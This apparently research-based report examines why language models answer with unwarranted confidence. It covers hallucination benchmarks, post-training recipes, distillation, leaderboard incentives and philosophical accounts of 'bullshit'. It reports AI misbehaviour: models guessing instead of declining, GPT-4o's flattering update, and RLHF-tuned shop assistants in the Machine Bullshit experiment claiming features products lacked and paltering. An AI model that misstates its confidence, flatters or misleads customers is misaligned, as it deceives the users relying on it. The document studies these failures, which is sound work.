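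Search tools would change the results in the other direction, because they should help models that know less. An assistant that looks up the heating value of coal coke doesn't need to remember it. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well. In their example, a model is asked about MCP, which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results.

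Search also makes it more important that a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. A cautious model with little knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, can use a search engine for the questions it would otherwise decline. DeepSeek V4 Pro would give an operator far fewer indications that a search is needed, because it answered nearly every question.

A model's hallucination rate on one test is also a poor guide to its rate on another. On OpenAI's SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 33%, while the larger GPT-5 had a rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. The models, questions and prompts all differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but neither rate is a fixed property of OpenAI's training.

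### The questions and the evaluator

Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original questions, which developers could have used in training. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This comparison is a weak test for leaks, because Artificial Analysis chose the new public questions so that the two sets would give consistent results, and developers had no chance to train on the newly published questions beforehand. The private questions protect the scores better, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

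The age of a model's training data is a smaller concern. Newer models gained little from more recent training data, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on facts that first became available in 2025.

GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, so their style may suit OpenAI's models. The filtering could also work against some models, because the researchers used existing models' results to make sure the questions were hard enough. Models released later didn't go through that filter, which could explain part of the rise in accuracy since November 2025.

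Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, originally graded the answers. The researchers chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did. Short factual answers leave a grader little room for favouritism. However, the rules are strict, and the grading instructions include an example in which "1.5" counts as incorrect because the right answer is version 1.5.0 of the NumPy software library. The hallucination rate therefore includes some answers that most people would call incomplete rather than invented. This should affect all models, especially those that answer more questions.

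Artificial Analysis also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.5 before its release to test all five effort settings, but Artificial Analysis still published the unflattering 86% hallucination rate. The greater weakness is that nearly all of these figures come from a single evaluator.

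## How open-weight and proprietary training differ

Publishing a model's parameters does not change how it was trained. If open-weight and proprietary models differ in how confidently they answer, the reason must be what their developers rewarded, whose answers they trained the models to imitate, or which rankings they tried to climb. Developers disclose different amounts about these choices, from complete training data to a few general sentences.

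### A complete recipe: Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Ai2 released the data, the code and a checkpoint for each of the three stages, which were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2 explicitly targeted honesty about uncertainty at the DPO stage.

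To build the preference pairs, the researchers had four models answer each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. These were the main honesty scores:

| Answer | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Confident and entirely wrong | 1 |
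| Hedged and entirely wrong | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 3 |
| Right but hedged | 4 |
| Right and confident | 5 |

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and is otherwise entirely wrong. Its average honesty score is 1 + 4*p* if the model states it confidently and 2 + 2*p* if the model hedges, while "I don't know" scores 3. All three are equal when *p* is 50%. Below that, "I don't know" scores best, and above it, a confident answer does. Hedging never scores best, because its score is always halfway between the other two.

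If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average score is 3.8 for stating it confidently, 3.4 for hedging and 3 for declining to answer. This scoring would therefore reward DeVilling's hypothetical model, which is 70% sure of each trivia answer, for stating them all flatly. However, the rating instructions make an exception for partly wrong answers, which can still get a 5 if they specify exactly what is uncertain.

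The other three ratings can add to the incentive to answer. If, for example, GPT-4o gives "I don't know" a 5 for truthfulness but only a 1 for both helpfulness and instruction following, the average with the 3 for honesty is 2.5. If a confident answer averages 4.75 when right and 1.75 when wrong, it scores higher on average than declining whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. The real threshold depends on how GPT-4o applied the instructions, but averaging a target for honesty with other goals can clearly make it much less effective.

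GPT-4o also rated honesty without seeing a correct answer. If it couldn't produce the fact itself, its rating depended partly on how plausible the answer seemed. It was also one of the 22 outside models that supplied answers, so it sometimes rated its own. Lambert and colleagues tried four other judges, and average test results changed by at most 0.7 points, but none of those tests measured calibration. They also chose the final mix of preference data by average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following and safety, so a mix that improved only calibration would have had no advantage.

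The RLVR reward included no honesty score. That fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that RLVR partly reversed Tülu 3's increase in abstention.

Lambert and colleagues report these scores for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. PopQA tests factual recall, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model rates an assistant's answers higher than those of a reference model.

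| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| MMLU | 84.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |

DPO raised the model's approval score by 19 points, while its factual recall stayed flat and its maths score fell by 3.5 points. Critics would predict those two results, but the model's MMLU score rose by 2 points, and RLVR more than recovered the loss in maths. Better organisation or closer attention to the request would also raise the approval score, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the answers sounded more confident.

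### What changed in Olmo 3

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts Tülu 3's methods for Ai2's OLMo 2, and Ettinger and colleagues extend them for Olmo 3. Their list of targeted skills covers reasoning over long texts, function calling, coding, instruction following, general chat and knowledge recall, but not expressing uncertainty.

Most of the SFT answers for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, came from two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, the researchers dropped the judge and marked an answer from Qwen3 32B as preferred over one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, whatever the answers contained. This rewards every trait that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one. If the larger model hedges less, training will discourage hedging, even on questions where it is justified.

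Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO had this kind of side effect on length. It taught verbosity along with quality because the larger model wrote longer answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without extended reasoning, they limited the length difference between paired answers in the chat data to 100 tokens. The pairs are public, so anyone could check them for a similar difference in hedging.

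The reinforcement learning stage used programs to check maths, code and precise instructions, and Qwen3 32B to grade open-ended chat. The model answers each prompt several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times. It answers correctly twice and wrongly five times, and once says it can't tell. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and all the others −0.25. Training therefore discourages admitting doubt as much as answering wrongly. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the researchers discard the group, so the model doesn't learn to decline problems it never solves.

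They also removed the KL penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to 0 in the earlier formula. In practice, training stops before the model always gives its highest-reward answer, but the objective no longer penalizes extreme probabilities.

The published checkpoints show that training can improve one kind of competence without improving another. On the MATH test, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 65.1% after SFT, 79.6% after DPO and 87.3% after reinforcement learning. On PopQA, it scored 16.5%, 20.7% and 14.1% after the same stages. Those scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so the final drop may partly come from more refusals. Still, the improvement in maths doesn't justify trusting the model more on obscure facts. It answered 3.3% of a set of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, but 79.2% with a search tool.

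### Open-weight models with partial reports

Meta trained Llama 3 directly to recognise the limits of its knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure, which starts from passages of text. Take a passage that gives the year a bridge opened:

1. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage, such as "When did the bridge open?"
2. It answers the question several times without the passage.
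3. Llama 3, acting as a judge, checks the answers against the passage.
4. It also judges how informative the answers are, which separates real attempts from evasions.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which Meta adds to the training data.

This procedure checks the model's answers against a text, so it can catch errors that the model makes every time, which comparing repeated answers cannot do. Its weakness is in generalizing to new questions. The model has to learn which features of a question predict a wrong answer, and Yax and colleagues' experiments suggest that models do this much better on questions close to their training data.

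The procedure also concentrates on questions that the model consistently gets wrong. A question that it gets right half the time doesn't produce a refusal, and no step teaches the model to say "probably". Llama 3.1 405B later had one of the lower hallucination rates in the first AA-Omniscience results, which is consistent with the training having worked. But Meta didn't release versions trained with and without the refusals, so outsiders can't measure their effect.

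Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a reward for which the model graded its own open-ended answers against written rules, some of which discouraged disclaimers and hedges. Moonshot acknowledged that this could favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. This is unusually direct evidence for the second part of the critics' claim, because it comes from the developer of a widely used model, but it doesn't show how the model behaved after training. In April 2026 a later version, Kimi K2.6, declined to answer far more readily than most of its rivals, perhaps because Moonshot had changed the training by then.

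DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes a simpler reward for reasoning training, based on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Such a reward encourages guessing, according to the argument in OpenAI's paper on hallucination. DeepSeek's V4 models guessed on nearly every question they couldn't answer, but they came out more than a year after the report, so it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained them.

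### What proprietary developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards with their releases. These cards mostly report tests of the finished model. Other documents describe how the companies want their models to behave.

OpenAI's May 2024 Model Spec, the first version of its public rules for model behaviour, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Tülu 3's honesty scores follow the same order, so unnecessary hedging lowers the rank of a right answer in both.

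OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes giving the model tasks it couldn't complete, for example by disabling the tools it needed, and rewarding it for admitting this. Like Llama 3's refusal training, this rewards the model for recognising failure, but it covers what the model can do in a given situation as well as the facts it remembers.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Google's model cards for Gemini describe its post-training data only in broad categories, such as human preference data, and list hallucination as a known limitation.

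Honesty about uncertainty was a stated goal for some models in both groups, but the proprietary developers don't say how much that goal counted. With Tülu 3, an outsider can work out when the honesty score favours a guess, look at the preference pairs and train a model without them. OpenAI ranks outcomes but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how sure a model has to be before answering is the better choice.

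### Copying a stronger model

Developers train many open-weight models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". If they can see the teacher's probabilities, the standard objective is to minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. If the teacher is a proprietary service, they often have only its text, which they use for ordinary SFT. The student then trains on the same flat statement, "It's Dodoma", whether the teacher's internal confidence was 99% or 60%.

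*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's output. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, fluent style and followed instructions better, and crowdworkers had trouble telling how far the models still lagged behind ChatGPT. But the models' factual accuracy, coding and problem solving improved little.

That result is close to the critics' idea of display without competence, though the cause was imitation, not a reward for confidence. It also concerns models with at most 13 billion parameters, trained on short chat answers in 2023. Later students have copied long, worked-out reasoning, with very different results. Ettinger and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on R1's output. Here it is next to Alibaba's own assistant of the same size:

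| Test | Alibaba's assistant | Distilled from DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.7% | 70.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 28.0% | 26.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (approval by a model judge) | 81.9% | 26.2% |

This reverses the 2023 pattern. The distilled model was far better at maths and science, but its approval score from the judge was much lower. The 81.9% score for Alibaba's assistant may be too high, because Lambert and colleagues report only 47.7% for the larger 72-billion-parameter version. Even so, the distilled model scored well below 47.7%. Its factual recall didn't improve, which fits the older finding. A student model can learn how to work through problems from examples, but it doesn't learn facts that the examples leave out.

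Imitating a stronger model can also stop helping. When Ettinger and colleagues gave an early Olmo 3 model further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. Using the same answers as the preferred responses in DPO pairs raised the average to 72.9.

#### Whether calibration carries over

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the standard distillation objective passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration, so a student can copy its teacher's overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions by training one student on the teacher's answer probabilities and another on the output of a probe of the teacher's internal activations.

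| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 points |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe reading the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
| Student trained on the probe's output | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

The first student picked up much of the teacher's overconfidence but little of its competence. The second was slightly more accurate and much less overconfident, so distillation can pass on appropriate doubt if the training material contains it. The probe needs access to the teacher's activations, so outsiders can't use this method when the teacher is proprietary. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the second student's confidence was any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

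The training method also affects how useful a model's confidence is. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares SFT on a teacher's correct reasoning, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. After SFT, the model's confidence during reasoning was useful, for instance for deciding when to stop. Reinforcement learning produced the most useful confidence in finished answers. After on-policy distillation, finished answers with higher confidence were less likely to be correct, so filtering for the most confident ones made results worse.

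The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when a student acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic in situations the teacher could recover from but the student can't. Small errors also lead the student into situations the teacher never met. The survey found that researchers have hardly tested whether calibration holds in smaller agents.

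Proprietary models also influence open-weight ones through their judgements. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3, so the training data reflects how it rated confident and hedged answers. The rating method came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which system prompts told some models to use words like "probably" and "perhaps" when unsure, or to end with a percentage for their confidence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses prompts of this kind. Some preference data therefore contains hedges and confidence scores, contrary to the general pattern that Leng and colleagues described, and the judge's ratings determine whether the answers containing them are preferred.

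### The pull of public votes

Developers also compete for users' approval. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. They have no answer key, so a voter who can't check an answer has to judge it by other things, including how confident it sounds. The experiments on human raters described earlier suggest that hedged answers get fewer votes.

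*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. If they differed, choosing the winner would select for whatever voters liked.

Developers with access to Arena data can also use it to adapt their models to the site. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In the researchers' experiments, training on even a limited amount of this data improved results on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112%. They conclude that the models were becoming better suited to the Arena rather than better in general. They didn't measure confidence, so the study shows a strong incentive to please voters but not whether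 voters' preference for confident answers drove the gains.

The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top of the Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model whose parameters people could download. An open-weight developer was thus under the same pressure to win votes as its proprietary competitors.

In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI released it even though some of its own testers had felt that something was off.

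Flattery differs from overconfidence, since a flattering model may become less confident and give up a correct answer as soon as the user objects. But the incident shows that rewarding users' approval can change a widely used assistant in ways that don't serve them, and that ordinary tests can miss the change.

Developers can resist this pressure. Ettinger and colleagues accepted lower benchmark scores after DPO in return for shorter answers that their testers found easier to use. The model trained this way also performed better after reinforcement learning. However, Ai2 had less to lose on the Arena than the largest companies. According to Lambert and colleagues, as of November 2024 no developer had released the post-training data for any of the Arena's top 50 models.

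### Developers that release both kinds

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. OpenAI allows a close comparison because it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the proprietary GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b answered nearly every SimpleQA question, like the older proprietary o4-mini, and was usually wrong. The smaller GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half. Since the open-weight model resembled one proprietary model but not the other, the particular training seems to have mattered more than whether OpenAI released the parameters.

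Even these models differ in several ways. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its proprietary models or the training data for any of the three models. It also released gpt-oss-120b without its base model, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's guessing began in pretraining or later.

Google releases both the base and assistant versions of its open-weight Gemma models, so researchers can compare them before and after post-training. Gemma 3 4B became drastically overconfident during post-training, by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' measure. Google says it trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model, so the overconfidence could have come from the teacher, from later rewards or from the small model's limited ability to copy the teacher. Nobody outside Google can separate these explanations without access to the teacher. The result is also weak evidence about Gemini, which is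 larger and was trained differently.

Alibaba and Meta also release both kinds, but comparisons within those companies have the same problems. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from its larger ones, so even open-weight models from the same family can be trained differently. A company may also keep its newest methods for the models it sells, in which case its open-weight models would differ partly because they were trained with older methods. A proprietary service may also add hidden instructions or search tools that a downloaded model doesn't come with.

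### What outsiders can test

Open checkpoints let researchers vary one part of training and observe the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several suitable model families. OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so comparing the two could help show whether the order matters. Olmo 3 7B has three lines of post-training from one base model, including one that applies reinforcement learning without any SFT. That line is relevant to the critics' claim because any overconfidence it develops can't come from imitating confident example answers after pretraining.

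Outsiders can also rerun the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did this for OLMo 2, using Ai2's code and, for the RLVR stages, its original commands. The study was about detecting which texts a model had been trained on, but the same approach would work for studying confidence. For example, researchers could train one model with the honesty scores in the preference data and one without them.

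The replication also shows how difficult it is to be "fully open" in practice. Ai2's logged SFT run for the 1-billion-parameter model started from a checkpoint that isn't public. It also summed the loss over tokens, while the replication averaged it, which can change how much each example counts. The comparison between the replication's main model and its control was still fair because both used the same settings.

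Access to a model's parameters also makes it possible to correct its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence more accurately. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer the best single confidence figure would score 0.230, so the trained model had learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, not just to lower its confidence on every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe another method, which uses a base model's better-calibrated probabilities to correct the assistant built from it. This works only if the developer has released the base model.

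The main limit of such experiments is still their scale, because a cause found in a small open model may matter less in a much larger one. Outsiders can compare versions of a proprietary model, as with the two Gemini previews, but usually can't find out why they differ. Outsiders know the cause of GPT-4o's flattery only because OpenAI explained it.

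## Whether "trained to perform" is the right description

DeVilling reports that in October 2024 a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model had no access to a clock, but it answered 3:47 p.m. When the user asked if it was sure, it apologised and said it had no live data. Calling this a performance of knowledge could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

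| Reading | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training causes the model to sound sure | The model sounds sure more often after training than before, and nothing else has changed |
| Training selects for sounding sure | Replies earn more reward because they sound sure, and the model then produces more of them |
| The model intends to sound sure | Something inside the model works like an aim to appear confident, and it adapts the wording to the reader |

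The Tokyo exchange fits all three. It also fits a model that copied the usual form of an answer from its training text, so we can't tell from examples like this which is correct.

Training can make a model's wording confident even when no reward favours confidence, and a reward that does favour it can change nothing if the model already sounds sure almost all the time. It would be much harder to establish that a model intends to sound confident. Researchers could tell a model that the reader will check its answer, or that the reader can't, and see whether its wording changes while its internal signals of doubt stay the same. But the model might just have learned to write more cautiously whenever a prompt mentions checking, so they would also need to test many different situations and show that changing some internal state changes the behaviour.

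### Sober's sorting toy

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish what a process selects from what it selects for. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as four stacked platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. If you put balls of several sizes on top and shake, only the smallest reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for their size rather than their color.

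In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that no facts about nature could settle which of two linked traits was selected for. Sober replies that facts about causes can settle it. The toy's mechanism would stop a large green ball and let a small red one through, even if the toy contains no such balls.

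Training might make confident wording more common because the reward depends on it, or because it accompanies something else that the reward depends on. Suppose a model gives 50 unhedged answers, 35 of them right, and 50 hedged answers, 20 of them right. A program rewards every right answer and ignores the wording. Of the 55 rewarded answers, 64% are unhedged. If the model learned to write in those proportions, unhedged answers would rise from 50% to 64% of the total, even though the reward selected only for correctness.

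This by-product is not guaranteed, because many training methods only compare answers to the same question. If a model answers every easy question plainly and hedges on every hard one, these methods never compare a plain answer with a hedged one, so they don't favor plain wording. They favor it only if plain answers are right more often than hedged answers to the same question. That could easily happen, for example if a model states its usual answer plainly and hedges the unusual ones.

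The toy example is also misleading because training doesn't throw answers away. Luque objects to it on similar grounds as a picture of evolution, and proposes a game in which no ball is ever removed. Blue balls triple in each generation and red ones double, so one of each becomes 243 blue and 32 red by the sixth generation. Reward training is closer to this game. It multiplies the odds of replies that earn more reward, so hedges can become rare even if they always earn some.

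### Telling the two kinds of selection apart

To find out whether a reward selects for correctness or confidence, researchers have to vary the two independently. They need right and wrong answers, each in a confident and a hedged version. The table shows what each answer would score under three kinds of reward. The last row uses the RLCR formula and treats a confident answer as 100% confidence and a hedged one as 50%.

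| Reward | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For confident wording only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| For correctness and accurate confidence | 1 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.25 |

Only wrong answers can separate the last two rewards, since both favour plain wording when the answer is right. The tests by Leng and Fein and their colleagues included wrong answers, and the reward models still favoured the confident versions. That is selection for display, although in Fein's stronger reward models the preference also depended partly on correctness.

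However, a hedge changes what an answer means. "I think it's Dodoma" expresses less certainty than "It's Dodoma", and that is useful information when the answer is wrong. A reward can therefore depend on wording without being faulty, but it is faulty if it gives the same bonus for sounding sure whether the answer is right or wrong.

To check whether the bonus also changes the trained model, researchers have to train with and without it. Leng and colleagues did this by repairing a reward model. In Damani's experiments, by contrast, RLVR seems to have raised stated confidence even though the reward did not depend on it.

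### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

Some critics call the problem "bullshit", in the sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, he argues that bullshitters don't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the right effect, whereas liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it. Bullshit can therefore be true, so we can't determine whether a model produces it by counting the model's errors. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshitters may not deceive us about the facts, but they always try to deceive us about what they are up to.

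The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to ChatGPT in 2024. They call speech that is merely indifferent to truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speech that is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which aims at text that reads as if a person wrote it. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, because it depends on whether a program can intend anything.

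The first half of this argument would also apply to a pocket calculator, which has no intentions either. Yet nobody calls a calculator's results bullshit, because its designers made the output depend on the right answer. The question is whether anything in a language model's design or training does the same. The argument also rests mainly on next-word prediction, so it applies to base models as much as to assistants. If the argument is right, post-training didn't create the models' indifference to truth, although it may have made their output more persuasive.

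Hicks and his colleagues also doubted that connecting a model to a database would help much, because they thought the model would use the information only to sound more convincing. But Olmo 3 did much better on factual questions when it had a search tool, which counts against their view.

### Whether truth carries a gradient

DeVilling's version of the argument is about RLHF and doesn't require the model to have intentions. He defines an assertion as bullshit when its forcefulness depends on the impression it makes on the audience rather than on the evidence for it. He argues that human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, which creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". If he's right, making an answer truer without changing anything else doesn't increase its reward, so in Sober's terms, training doesn't select for truth.

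The description "trained to perform" is false of RLVR, where only a correct final answer earns the reward. DeVilling limits his analysis to RLHF. He acknowledges that some other methods reward correct reasoning steps, but objects that none of them explicitly rewards admitting ignorance. His objection was reasonable for the methods he discusses, but RLCR rewards low confidence in wrong answers.

"Trained to perform" is too strong a description even for RLHF. In Hosking's study, factual errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings, though much less than refusals did. DeVilling cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians', and points out that nobody checked accuracy separately. We therefore can't tell whether the preferred answers were also more accurate.

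If training rewarded truth only weakly, much of his concern would still be justified. For example, raters might choose a right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time when the wording is the same, and an unhedged answer over a hedged one 90% of the time when the content is the same. The reward model's formula would then give 0.41 points for being right and 2.2 for sounding sure.

| Answer | Score |
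|---|---|
| Right and plain | 2.6 |
| Wrong and plain | 2.2 |
| Right and hedged | 0.4 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they show how the two incentives interact. The highest-scoring answer is both right and plain, so the model doesn't have to choose between confidence and accuracy. If it doesn't know the answer, it can't reliably earn the 0.41 points for being right, but it can still earn 2.2 by sounding sure. We would therefore expect the most misplaced confidence on questions where the model lacks the knowledge, even though correct answers score higher.

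DeVilling proposes to measure the problem with a ratio:

Φ = average confidence of the wording / average support from evidence

A value well above 1 means the wording is more confident than the evidence allows. He says the ratio isn't ready for use, because nobody has a good measure of evidential support. The ratio also has the same weakness as a pooled calibration score. If one answer has a confidence of 0.9 and support of 0.5, and another has the reverse, Φ is exactly 1 although both answers are misleading.

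### What *Machine Bullshit* measured

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth directly. For each statement, they estimated the model's internal belief *p*, the probability it gave to the statement being true when they asked in multiple-choice form. They recorded its explicit claim *y* as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is:

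Index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (average *p* when *y* = 1 − average *p* when *y* = 0) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Systematic liars, who always claim the opposite of what they believe, also score near 0, which fits Frankfurt's point that liars keep track of the truth.

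The main experiment simulated a shop. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer saw only their prices and asked about one feature. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about that feature in the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with versions fine-tuned by RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

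| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED display. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that the information for two of the sets didn't specify the panel type. After RLHF, it suggested that both could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

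Averaged over the three conditions, the share of Llama-3-8B's claims that matched its information fell from 71% to 44%. Positive claims increased while accuracy dropped, which is close to what critics describe. Liang and colleagues report that the model's internal beliefs didn't degrade in the same way, so it seems to have kept the information and stopped reporting it. They also report that the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

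However, the index can rise without the model becoming more indifferent. Take ten statements with beliefs of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A model that claims a statement is true whenever its belief exceeds 50% has an index of 0.13. If it claims that all but the least likely statement are true, the index is 0.48. Its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs, but it now claims that statements are true at much lower levels of belief. The trained Llama-3-8B may be partly like this, since it still made the positive claim more often when it was true (98%) than when it was false (68%). A completely indifferent model would have made it equally often in both cases. The index is undefined if a model claims that every statement is true.

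The index values for proprietary models are even less useful. Liang and colleagues report 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they tested only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. With so little variation in what was true, beliefs and claims had little room to vary together. The published correlations also don't match the index values. GPT-4o-mini's correlation is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952. The other entries have the same problem, and all of them would match if every correlation were a tenth of its printed size.

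After RLHF, the shop assistant made 55.6% more unverified claims, but it also used 26.8% more "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "may help". "Paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, increased by 57.8% and did buyers the most harm. Training therefore seems to have favoured making the product look good, sometimes through confident wording and sometimes through vagueness. These categories are hard to judge, however. A language model assigned the labels, and it usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

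Liang and colleagues treat the models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, counting the outcomes a model favours as its "effective intent". Their experiments support the claim that this training caused the misleading answers, but don't establish an intention to mislead, because they never tested whether an assistant stops exaggerating when the customer can also see the features.

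### Indifference or missing checks

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, instead asks whether a system can detect and correct new errors. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a language model that has only seen similar reports. But recalibration and repeat tests can expose the instrument's errors, while nothing corrects the model's figure.

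On this view, truth has some influence on a language model's answers, because people wrote and corrected much of its training text in response to the facts and the model inherits some of those corrections. Once training ends, though, a new fact can't affect its answers unless something supplies it, such as a search tool, a sensor or a program that runs the model's code and returns the errors. Reynolds expects each addition to help mainly with the tasks that need it. For example, search should help with missing records, while feedback from human ratings should improve conversation before it improves accuracy.

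Reynolds proposes tests but reports no measurements. His account fits Olmo 3's gain from search. It fits the shop experiment less well. The assistant there already had the facts and misreported them, so giving a model better access to facts won't be enough if its training rewards ignoring them.

### Role play and assertion

Describing a model as performing does not require claiming that it believes or intends anything. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. The character may be confident, or even deceptive, without the program itself having those traits.

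They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The chatbot was playing the part of someone who had chosen an object, without having chosen one itself. A model that states a different birthday each time a user asks is doing something similar.

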